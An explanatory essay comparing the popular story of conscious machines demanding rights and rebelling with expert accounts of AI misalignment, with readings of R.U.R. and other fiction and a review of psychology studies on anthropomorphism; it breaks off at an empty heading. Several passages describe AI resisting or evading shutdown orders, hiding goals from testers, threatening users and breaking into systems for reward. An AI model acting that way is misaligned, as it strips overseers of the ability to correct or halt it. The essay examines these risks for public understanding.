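# Public fear of human-like AI demanding rights, and how it differs from expert concern about AI risk

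## Rebellion and misalignment, two accounts of how AI could go wrong

In one familiar fear of artificial intelligence (AI), a machine becomes conscious, resents the people who control it, often demands the rights of a person, and rebels. Researchers who warn about AI mostly describe misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Both accounts can end with people unable to stop a machine they built, but the causes differ, so people would need to watch for different signs and respond differently.

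In a hypothetical case, a firm uses an AI system to match invoices to payments overnight. One night, an employee orders the system to stop, but it continues.

In the rebellion story, the AI carries on because it has become self-aware and is no longer willing to work without pay for people who can switch it off whenever they like. By breakfast, the employee finds a message on the screen asking the firm to recognise the system as an equal. The fight starts when the firm refuses.

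On the misalignment account, an AI system could ignore an order to stop without being conscious or wanting freedom. Suppose developers give a system one point for every invoice it matches, then order it to stop when it has matched 600 out of 1,000. Stopping would leave its score at 600, while carrying on would bring it to 1,000. If the score doesn't account for obeying the order, carrying on ranks higher. The developers could subtract 500 points for ignoring an order to stop, which would reduce the score for carrying on to 500 and make stopping the better choice. But a system able to keep the order from reaching it would still collect the full 1,000.

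The arithmetic is a simplification, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not usually add up points as they work. The score matters during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever behaviour scored well. The trained model has tendencies that nobody wrote down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that such training rewards a system for what it does, while why it behaves that way remains largely unknown, and that many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

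### The terms

Optimisation means searching for the option that scores highest on some measure. *The HAL dilemma*, an essay from the think tank Brookings, describes all current AI systems as "optimization engines". That description fits the invoice system better than a chatbot in conversation, though developers use optimisation to train both.

The measure is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. An online platform, for example, counts clicks because it can't measure satisfaction directly. A proxy can diverge from what it stands for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, describes an experiment in which people's feedback on a model's answers served as the proxy for correctness. The feedback made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that they were right, but didn't make them right more often.

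Even without a bad proxy, a system can become misaligned by learning the wrong lesson from a sensible goal. The same review describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Developers, users and society at large may also intend different things, so a system can do exactly what its developer wanted and still be misaligned from everyone else's point of view.

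Discussing the rebellion story requires another set of terms. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) defines consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, such as seeing red or tasting sweetness, and sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Writers often use the two words interchangeably. Moral status is the property of mattering morally for one's own sake, and on what Fernandez and colleagues take to be the standard view, a being has it because it can suffer. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. It does not require the capacity to suffer, since corporations have it.

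The idea of a machine demanding its rights combines three claims: that the machine feels, that it matters morally because it feels, and that the law should recognise it because it matters. Each of these inferences needs its own argument. The law already recognises corporations, which feel nothing, so a legislature could do the same for a machine without feelings.

### Intelligence, consciousness, malice and human likeness

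The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* divides the popular scenario into three mistakes: locating the danger in consciousness, in evil, or in robots. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it had a reason to clear up the confusion, but the division is useful whatever one thinks of the risk. Robots are a special case of human likeness. Intelligence belongs on the list too, because people who tell the rebellion story tend to assume that enough intelligence brings consciousness, evil, and human likeness with it.

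The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness is mostly about being. An intelligent system achieves complex goals by flexible means, while a conscious one has experiences, so there is something it is like to be it. People expect the two to arrive together because they find both in themselves. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the counterexample of a hypothetical program that solves calculus problems better than most people do, but that few would consider conscious. That example covers only narrow skills. For broader ones, *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a body of research that separates consciousness from intelligence, language, attention and the sense of self, which all seem to accompany it in humans.

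Whether any AI system is conscious remains in dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that the systems of the day were conscious, and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. The survey predates ChatGPT by two years, so it is a weak guide to current opinion. Seth doubts that familiar kinds of AI could be conscious, but he notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, thinks conscious machines already exist.

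The misalignment argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious. The Future of Life Institute observes that it makes no difference to a pedestrian hit by a driverless car whether the car felt anything. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that a misaligned AI must be conscious to be a threat, since developers train systems to behave strategically whether or not the systems consciously strategise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines "deception" as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming an inner life.

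Misalignment does not require consciousness, but ideas about consciousness could still affect what an AI system does. This is a narrower claim than the common one that consciousness is irrelevant to the risk. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) raises the case of an AI system that believes it is conscious and concludes that it is a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more welfare than others do that maximising the total means giving it everything. Such a system might decide that morality required it to favour AI over humans, even to the point of killing them all. This is a conjecture about how a machine would reason, and it depends on the system's belief about itself, which could be false.

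An AI system could harm people without malice. The Future of Life Institute compares this to people flooding an anthill when they build a dam, not because they hate ants but because the ants are in the way. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's version of the comparison. The worry is that a very capable system might pursue a goal that consumes something people need, harming them as a by-product. Real behaviour can still look spiteful. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this as misalignment because nobody had intended such outputs. Rendall and colleagues also see evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward, and they cite the investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The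 pursuit of a reward can be enough to explain such a break-in, even if it looks malicious.

People disagree about whether a machine can pursue a goal partly because they mean different things by "goal". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models clearly cannot have a purpose because they are merely algorithms running on a device, but grants that the consequences of an entity's actions matter more than whether it is conscious. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the limited sense that "it is trying to hit the target" is the shortest description of what it does, and that sense is enough to explain why it is dangerous.

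Human likeness affects how people judge a machine far more than it affects what the machine can do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts scientists, who judge whether an AI is conscious by looking at its architecture, with users, who form an impression in conversation from human-like signals that developers design their products to give off. Seth notes that nobody, to his knowledge, has claimed that the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold is conscious, although it is rather similar internally to the chatbots that some people believe have feelings. People judge them differently because chatbots talk. The same bias could mislead people about danger, since an invoice system with no face or voice would not frighten them even if it were dangerous.

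### The accounts side by side

| | Rebellion story | Misalignment account |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI is | A conscious being, much like a person | A capable system, conscious or not |
| Why it acts | It resents control and wants freedom | What it pursues differs from what people meant |
| Warning sign | An open demand | Ordinary-looking behaviour, including good test results |
| What is lost | Human rule, which passes to the machines | The human ability to correct or halt the system |
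| What would help | Fair treatment and rights, or never building such a being | Better goals and training, testing, monitoring, a stop order that works |

The row on warning signs matters most in practice. Someone who expects a rebellion waits for the AI to declare it, but a misaligned system might give no such warning, because a system pursuing a goal its designers would reject has an incentive to hide that goal. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. Experts disagree about whether people would detect serious misalignment in time, and no one can say in advance exactly what it would look like. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem to playing chess against IBM's Deep Blue, where an observer could be confident that the computer would win without being able to predict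 its moves. The misalignment account therefore works less well as a story, because it describes an outcome without a fixed sequence of events leading to it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, because enough disruption would end human control by itself. The usual picture of a machine seizing power may therefore also mislead people about what loss of control involves.

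The remedies for the two problems can conflict. In the rebellion story, granting the machines rights might prevent the war. But Seth warns that if people give AI systems rights, they may be unable to turn them off even when the systems act against human interests, and on the misalignment account, the ability to turn them off is one of the most important things to keep. Experts are now also debating AI rights as an issue in its own right.

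The two accounts overlap more than the columns suggest. Brookings compares Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Skynet kills to preserve itself, while HAL kills to preserve its mission, so HAL, one of the best-known killer machines in cinema, is an example of too much obedience. Many researchers also hold that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay in operation, which is an example of what they call instrumental convergence. A real system that resisted shutdown for that reason could look very much like one that feared death.

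### The public and the experts

In surveys, "the public" means the adults pollsters sample, whatever they know about AI. "Experts" is a looser term that covers researchers who build and study AI systems, specialists in AI safety and policy, and philosophers and neuroscientists who study the mind. Knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an authority on sentience, or vice versa.

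The public and experts are each divided. Fernandez and colleagues, citing research from 2023, note that many people think AI could never be conscious. Those people can hardly believe the full rebellion story. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, while most thought it less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem.

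Both accounts raise the question of whether an AI would try to preserve itself. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will see that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies in the same essay that intelligence does not work that way, since a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources to make sure of delivering it. Others dispute that AI would have a survival instinct. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece from 2019, argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never acquired one. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, likens the development of AI to the domestication of animals, with designers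 selecting for friendliness and obedience. These last two arguments are good reasons to doubt that a machine would cling to life as an animal does, but they do not by themselves answer Hinton, who treats survival as a means to other goals. Mitchell's coffee example addresses his argument more directly.

Besides who is right about the risk, we can ask where the rebellion story came from, how many people believe it, and how far it departs from the technical argument. The last question is complicated because both fiction writers and scientists recognised the danger. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the harms that AI could do to society, credits fiction with recognising it first, citing Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Alan Turing followed in 1951, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener traced the risk to "the purpose put into the machine".

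## How fiction joined the demand for rights to the revolt

In Samuel Butler's 1863 essay, machines overtake humanity by evolving, and nobody calls for them to have rights. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", contains both a campaign for robot rights and a robot war, so readers may easily assume that one caused the other. In the familiar rebellion story, someone manufactures a servant, the servant begins to feel or becomes self-aware, its owners refuse to recognise it as a person, and it revolts or takes them to court.

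Each step adds something to the fear. Manufacture adds numbers, because a factory can make servants until they outnumber their owners. The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* contrasts Čapek's robots with Frankenstein's monster and the golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, which did damage only on a small scale. Feeling adds a motive, since a machine without feelings can injure people but can't resent them. The refusal puts the owners in the wrong, so the audience expects revenge and half believes the owners deserve it. In the last step, people lose either their power, through war, or their exclusive claim to be persons, through the courts.

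Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) had already linked a created being's demand for rights to its revolt. The creature asks his maker for a female companion and claims her as his right. Victor Frankenstein agrees, then changes his mind and tears the unfinished companion apart, and the creature kills Victor's closest friend and his bride. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, treats the novel as the model for later stories of creations rising up, although the creature is biological. In *R.U.R.*, Čapek expanded the revolt from one creature with a grievance against his maker to an entire workforce.

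### What happens in *R.U.R.*

R.U.R. stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on an island. The workers are made of synthetic flesh, which the factory mixes in vats like dough. Young Rossum, who designed them, left out everything that work doesn't require, such as the ability to feel happy or enjoy a walk. Harry Domin, the managing director, says the best worker is the cheapest one. A robot costs 120 dollars, does the work of two and a half people and has no fear of death. Domin offers to have his typist, Sulla, cut open to prove to a disbelieving visitor that she is a robot, and Sulla doesn't object.

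The visitor is Helena Glory of the League of Humanity, which has just over 2,000 members. The League wants to free the robots and have people treat them as equals. Hallemeier, the company's robot psychologist, asks whether that means the vote and a wage, and she says of course it does. He wonders what robots would spend the money on, since they enjoy nothing and would eat straw as readily as pineapple. The technical director offers to enrol the whole management in the League, since he also believes in looking after machines. No robot has asked for any of this, and Helena makes her first appeal for liberation to the managers because she mistakes them for robots.

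Ten years later, Dr Gall, the head of physiology, has secretly altered the temperament of a few hundred robots at Helena's urging. She was afraid that the robots would come to hate people, and hoped that making them more human would prevent it. Gall had already been working on giving robots a sense of pain, so that they would stop putting their hands into machinery. Meanwhile, governments have bought robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that the robots have massacred more than 700,000 people on a commander's orders.

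Radius, a robot to whom Gall gave an unusually large brain, is the first to explain what he wants. He has smashed some equipment and expects to be scrapped. When he tells Helena that he wants no master, she promises that nobody would give him orders and that he would be just like a human being. Radius turns this down, though it is nearly everything the League wanted. He wants to be the master of others, and when she offers him authority over robots, he says he means people. She saves him anyway, and he later leads the attack.

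In their leaflet, the robots call humans parasites, claim to be stronger and more intelligent, and order all robots to exterminate mankind and then return to work. The passages that Domin reads aloud don't mention votes, wages or equal treatment.

With the robots at the garden fence, the managers argue about who is to blame. Gall blames his alterations, which he thinks made the robots aware of their strength and taught them to hate. Busman, the commercial director, calculates that Gall altered only about one robot in a million. He blames the customers, whose orders kept the factory running until the robots were stronger than people, which he thinks made a revolt inevitable. Čapek doesn't settle the argument, but Busman's calculation doesn't rule out Gall's explanation. Gall altered Radius and also Damon, who was sold to a firm in Le Havre, where the first robot union appears, and who later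 joins the robot government. A few hundred altered robots could have led the rest, who won because there were so many of them.

In the last act, the robots explain their revolt to Alquist, the company's builder and the last human alive. One wanted to be like people. Radius wanted to live, and considered robots more capable than people. Another says they had to become the masters because people had given them weapons. Damon concluded from history books that being like people means dominating and killing. The wish to be like people comes closest to a demand for equality, but the robots pursued it by copying the way people treat one another.

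*R.U.R.* therefore includes a demand for rights, a refusal and a revolt, but does not link them as rebellion stories usually do. The robots never cite the company's refusal of the League's demands as a reason for the war. Helena's sympathy may have done more to cause it than Domin's indifference, because she persuaded Gall to change the robots. Someone watching the play could conclude that the mistake was to give workers feelings. At the end, two of Gall's robots fall in love and each offers to die for the other. Alquist, the last living human, recognises them as a new Adam and Eve.

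### Machines that ask for themselves

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, complained in his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that science fiction had endlessly repeated the plot in which robots destroy their creators. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". His own robots follow three laws, in order of priority: they may not harm a human being, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who researches AI narratives at the university, describes the laws as a storytelling device, because there would be no story if they worked perfectly.

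In Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), a robot seeks rights through two centuries of litigation and lobbying instead of revolt. Andrew, a household robot, earns money from his woodcarving and asks to buy his freedom. A court grants it, reasoning that nobody may deny freedom to a mind advanced enough to understand and want it. But the second law still binds a free robot, so when two strangers order Andrew to take himself apart, he has to obey. He gradually replaces his body with organic parts and campaigns to be recognized as human. He succeeds only after giving up the immortality that set him apart, by arranging for his brain to decay. *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* (Blum, 2016) proposes using Asimov's robots to study what being human means through beings that others try to exclude.

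*The Measure of a Man*, a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is about a narrower right. A scientist wants to dismantle Data, an android officer, to learn how to build more of him. Data refuses and tries to resign, but the scientist argues that Data is the fleet's property and can do neither. At the hearing, Data's captain replies that thousands of Datas would be a race, and that owning them would be slavery. The judge rules that Data has the legal right to choose for himself, though she admits she can't tell whether he has a soul.

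*The Second Renaissance* (2003) is a two-part film from *The Animatrix*, the animated companion to the *Matrix* films. In it, a domestic robot kills the owner who meant to scrap it and testifies in court that it did not want to die. The prosecution defends an owner's right to destroy property, and the robot loses. Governments begin destroying machines like it, and the survivors found their own state, which applies to join the United Nations. The UN rejects the application, and war follows. The film includes both the demand for rights and the revolt, and makes the refusal a direct cause of the war, although the first killing comes before anyone has asked for rights.

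Netflix's *The Electric State* (2025) is set in an alternative 1990s, after a war between humans and robots. The robots, built for service and entertainment, demanded their freedom, lost the war and went into exile in a walled-off desert. The heroine befriends them, and the villain runs the technology company whose machines defeated them.

Asimov, *Star Trek* and *The Electric State* side with the machine. *The Second Renaissance* does too for much of its length, but it later shows the victorious machines experimenting on human prisoners. The robots in the television series *Westworld* and *Humans* also have a strong case for rejecting the servitude their makers programmed into them. In these plots, humans tend to get peace if they recognize the machines' rights and war if they refuse, which would make rights a form of safety measure. Čapek offers no such reassurance, because Radius wants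 more than equality. Sympathy doesn't remove the fear either, because a machine with a just complaint has no reason to give it up, whereas an engineer could repair a fault.

### Slaves or workers

Several scholars read these plots as slave revolts. In *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave*, LaGrandeur (2012) links the artificial servant to a desire for mastery. He cites the historian Timothy Lenoir, who wrote that the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, wanted to be securely in control after the war. LaGrandeur objects that mastery is "tenuous". Louis Chude-Sokei argues in *The Sound of Culture* that ideas about machines and race developed together, so the robot inherited much from the figure of the Black slave. Despina Kakoudaki, in *Anatomy of a Robot*, also treats the mechanical servant as a way to return to the history of slavery and the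 question of who counts as a person.

In her chapter *Enslaved Minds*, Dihal applies the reading to *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels. She argues that giving a machine mental faculties raises an ethical problem that giving it muscle power does not. Human slaves were right to rebel, and an intelligent machine might be too.

Much of *R.U.R.* supports her. When Helena says that her village "employed" a robot, Domin corrects her, because people buy robots. According to Philosophy Now, the word "robot" comes from the Czech for servant or slave, and one of the play's main themes comes from Aristotle's defence of slavery. Aristotle remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Some robots in the play stop work, grind their teeth and smash whatever they are holding. Hallemeier calls this "robot cramp" and puts it down to a technical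 fault. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright had similarly classified running away from slavery as a disease.

Higbie's *Why Do Robots Rebel?* instead calls *R.U.R.* a play about workers' revolution, in which the robots become conscious of their collective situation and organise. They form a union and address their leaflet to the robots of the world. They spare Alquist as a fellow worker because he lays bricks, and they insist that production continue. The comparison with a slave revolt also has a problem, because enslaved people had feelings all along, whatever their owners claimed, whereas Gall has to alter the robots before they hate anyone. A slave-revolt reading that takes the managers' word for what robots lack repeats a slaveholder's excuse. The comparison holds up much better if robot cramp is early resistance, since the managers were then wrong from the beginning.

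Čapek thought critics made too much of the robots. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to the reference page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

The slave-revolt reading fits later fiction more closely. The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s had white men regaining authority over robots "who should be their slaves". Those stories made the same comparison with slavery but took the masters' side. By the time of *The Measure of a Man*, the hero was making the comparison on the machine's behalf. The history of slavery also helps explain why the machine asks for rights, since a demand for legal freedom makes little sense unless somebody owns the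 machine.

### The hopes behind the fears

People in these stories build the machines because they want something from them. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a corresponding fear. *R.U.R.* contains three of these pairs.

| Hope | Fear | In *R.U.R.* |
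|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Absent |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Domin promises a paradise without labour, and workers lose their jobs |
| Gratification: having one's desires fulfilled | Alienation: people becoming redundant to one another | Robots supply every want, and women stop having children |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us | Governments buy robot soldiers, who later fight for themselves |

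In Cave and Dihal's scheme, whether a hope or its paired fear comes true depends on whether people keep control. A robot army gives a government power over its enemies as long as it obeys, but the same strength makes it dangerous when it stops. In *R.U.R.*, Domin, one of the managers, wants to guard against this with a factory in every country, each producing robots of a different colour and language, trained to hate all the others so that they can never unite. A researcher who analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles for the workshops behind the Royal Society's report also found that control was a recurring motif in films about AI.

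Dihal explained in a lecture that the hopes are hard to separate from the fears because an imagined machine needs human-like qualities to do what we hope for, and those same qualities let it choose not to. For example, a robot soldier that can make its own decisions in battle might decide that it is on the wrong side.

A demand for rights is not one of the eight categories. Such a demand can turn a story about ease into one about uprising, as when servants tire of serving, but the robot soldiers of *R.U.R.* revolt without making one. The scheme sorts stories by what people stand to gain or lose, so it doesn't show how often the machine's motive is resentment. It also doesn't show how many readers share each fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, asked members of the public about the eight hopes and fears to find out.

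### Friendlier robots in Japan

If the fear comes partly from one culture's stories, other cultures might imagine AI differently. Japan is the usual example. According to the Royal Society's report, Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but portrays it more as a friend or tool than as a slave or servant. The report's examples are Astro Boy, the friendly robot hero of a manga series that ran from 1952 to 1968, and Tetsujin-28, a giant robot that works by remote control, so it has no will of its own and cannot rebel. The Royal Society announced the report in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat.

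These few famous characters can't show what a national literature is like. The workshops focused on the English-speaking West, and the report lists comparison with other regions as future research.

Japanese writers have also told the story of robots that rebel and demand rights, though friendly robots may well be more prominent in Japan. Astro Boy's own maker sells him to a circus, and in a storyline from the mid-1960s a robot called the Blue Knight leads others against human oppression, and Astro Boy eventually joins him. In the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program that has become self-aware asks for political asylum as a living being. A Tokyo animation studio and a Japanese director made *The Second Renaissance*, working from an American script.

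### Actors and antagonists

Fictional machines also resemble people for practical reasons. Film and television need bodies on the screen, and casting an actor is the cheapest way to get a convincing one. The Royal Society's report notes that viewers easily identify with the robots of *Westworld* because they are watching human actors express human emotions. Fictional machines tend to do human jobs, such as C-3PO's translating and diplomacy in *Star Wars*, so writers picture them as metal versions of the people they replace. People in the West also usually regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in their own image, as they did with gods and angels.

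Stories also need conflict. A world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot, according to the report. A machine that wants something gives the hero an opponent to argue with. A demand for freedom is especially convenient because audiences understand it at once and can see why neither side will give way. Studios also tend to repeat a formula that sells tickets. The director Lana Wachowski, who co-wrote *The Second Renaissance*, has complained that studios approve films on the basis of past films, and the report cites the long-running *Terminator* series as an example.

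Some writers have done without a human-like machine. The Minds that run society in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels are benevolent and spread across many systems. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a mainframe computer joins a revolt by human colonists and helps them win. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), everyone depends on a worldwide system that eventually breaks down and kills people. The Machine has no demands to make of them, so Forster built the conflict around a quarrel between a mother who worships it and a son who wants to see the surface of the Earth.

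## Why a machine with a human-like mind seems threatening

Forster's Machine has neither a face nor a grievance, but many famous fictional machines have both, and audiences readily see them as dangerous. Psychological research suggests how this could happen. A cue such as a face, a voice or an unprompted action leads people to attribute a mind to the machine. They then expect that mind to have human motives, such as resentment or ambition, which make the machine seem threatening.

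Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. Experiments support the idea that certain cues lead people to see a mind in a machine, and some show that human-like or independent machines seem more threatening. The rebellion story also depends on people expecting a machine with a mind to resent someone, but none of the experiments described below measured that expectation.

### From a cue to a mind

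Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, intentions or feelings to something that isn't human. In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people do it more at some times than others. The first is that people know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things, especially things that look or move like a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict what something will do, which makes people more inclined to see intentions in something that behaves unexpectedly. The third is the need for company, which gives lonely people more reason to see a machine as a companion.

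An employee whose invoice software ignores an order to stop could easily conclude that it doesn't want to stop, because she knows what refusal looks like in people and needs to guess what the software will do next. An engineer who had seen the scoring rule would have a better explanation. Although the three factors predict when people will see a mind, they don't predict whether people will fear it, since someone who wants company may be glad to find one.

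In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied which mental capacities people attribute to different beings. In an online survey, people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, and judged which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or planning. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions. Experience covers feelings such as pain, fear and joy, while agency covers capacities such as planning and self-control. Respondents gave the robot some agency but almost no experience. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, cite other studies that found one dimension or three, so the division into two is useful but not settled.

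A machine would need both experience and agency to rebel, because it would have to feel wronged and be able to do something about it. People also tend to hold a being responsible for what it does if they think it has agency, and to care about what happens to it if they think it has experience.

People readily infer that a machine can feel from signs that it can act independently. In one experiment, Pauketat and colleagues told some participants that an AI assistant could turn itself on and act independently, and told others that it could do neither. The first group rated the assistant's capacity to feel about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, although the description was about independence. Earlier researchers found that people attributed more sentience to shapes on a screen after watching them move as if towards a goal.

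People can react socially to a machine without attributing a mind to it. According to a long-standing theory called "computers are social actors", people automatically apply the habits of human conversation to computers. Someone who thanks a chatbot may not believe it has feelings.

It is less clear what people expect a machine's mind to want. Epley and his co-authors proposed that people start from what they know about people. If so, they may ask what they would want in the machine's place, and a person who worked without pay and could be switched off at any time would probably want to leave. But people can also imagine a mind that wants to help. Pauketat and colleagues cite research linking the perception of AI minds to unease, but also to greater trust in AI's moral decisions and more willingness to cooperate with it.

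### Machines that seem to feel

In 2012, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued that much of this unease comes from attributing experience to machines. They were trying to explain the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 hypothesis that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a close but imperfect resemblance repels them.

In the first experiment, people watched a video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either from the front, with its human-like face in view, or from behind, with its wiring exposed. Those who saw the face found the robot creepier and thought it more capable of feeling, and the difference in attributed feeling partly explained the difference in unease. In the second experiment, people saw no face and instead read about a powerful computer that could feel, one that could plan and act, or one with neither ability. The computer that could feel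 unnerved them most. In the third, people saw a photograph of a man and read that he was normal, that he couldn't plan or that he couldn't feel. They found the man without feelings the most unnerving. People seem to be disturbed when a machine can feel or a person can't, because they expect the opposite.

These experiments support a link between attributing feelings to a machine and being uneasy about it, but unease isn't the same as expecting harm. A wax figure can unsettle people who don't think it will hurt them or take their job. The evidence on feelings is also mixed. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, cite researchers who suggested that people would accept a robot more readily if it showed empathy. They propose that people want a robot's behaviour to match its appearance, which could explain why emotion helps in some robots and not in others.

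### Realistic and identity threats

Psychologists who study conflict between human groups distinguish two kinds of threat. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to a group's safety, jobs or resources. An identity threat, which some researchers call a symbolic threat, is a perceived danger to what makes the group distinct. A warehouse robot that looks nothing like a person can still pose a realistic threat to jobs. An android that passes for human could pose an identity threat by making people feel less special, even if it took nothing from them.

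Ferrari and colleagues tested whether a human-like appearance makes robots seem damaging to people and their identity. They showed each of 182 participants photographs of one robot, which was either a mechanical robot (such as a snake-shaped machine), a humanoid with a human shape but visible machinery, or an android built to look exactly like a person. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as that the robot lessened the value of human existence or would soon control humans. Androids averaged 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. The gap between androids and mechanical robots is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for psychology. But all three averages were below the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to disagree that the robots would do this damage, even when they were shown androids.

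Participants thought androids more capable of feeling than the other robots, as the chain would predict, but this did not explain why androids seemed more damaging. Once Ferrari and colleagues accounted for the type of robot, perceived damage had no significant relation to attributed feeling, though it was significantly related to ratings of how human the robot looked. People may therefore find a human-like robot threatening without first attributing a mind to it. The test was weak, though, because participants attributed little feeling to any of the robots. Even androids averaged only 2.39 out of 7, which left little variation that could explain differences in perceived damage.

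In a second study, 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, judged all three types. They rated androids at 4.47 for blurring the boundary between humans and machines, against 1.73 for mechanical robots. For damage, the ratings were 4.16 and 2.78, and the blurring accounted for part of that difference. These results fit the idea of an identity threat, but the damage scale also covered evil uses and loss of control, so it can't show how much of the perceived damage was to identity.

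In the first study, participants also thought the humanoids looked more like typical robots than the mechanical ones did (6.23 versus 5.07). Films may be one reason, since Broadbent (2016) observed in *Interactions With Robots* that film robots are often far more human-like than real ones. All the participants were Italian, but Ferrari and colleagues cite a similar result from Japan, where people judged androids more threatening than humanoids, so the country's friendly fictional robots evidently don't remove this fear.

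Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured the two threats separately. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some participants saw Geminoid HI-2, an android built as a copy of its engineer, and the rest saw NAO, a humanoid that is clearly a machine. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice. The video claimed either that new robots could perform tasks such as weightlifting, tennis and chess, or that they could outperform humans at them. Participants then answered questions about robots in general, again on scales from 1 to 7.

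| What participants saw and heard | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Humanoid, outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The android raised both threats, but only when people also heard that robots could outperform them. Hearing this made no significant difference when the robot was the humanoid. The interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each kind of threat. The two threats had a correlation of 0.65. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may see a capable humanoid as a useful machine under human control, and a capable android as a competitor. The study used only two robots, so participants may also have reacted to something particular to one of them, such as how friendly it seemed.

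Human likeness on its own mattered in the Italian experiments but not in the American one, perhaps because the questions differed. The Italians judged the robots in the photographs, while the Americans judged robots in general after watching only one speak. The Italian experiments also included snake-like and wheeled robots, which widened the contrast with the androids.

None of these robots had a will of its own. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied how people react when they believe robots are autonomous. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, describing a robot as autonomous increased the perceived threat to safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. It also made attitudes towards robots in general more negative and increased support for halting robotics research. But people who read that a machine is independent also tend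 to assume that it has feelings, so an experiment that varies only autonomy doesn't show whether they feel threatened by the autonomy or the feelings.

### Separating autonomy from sentience

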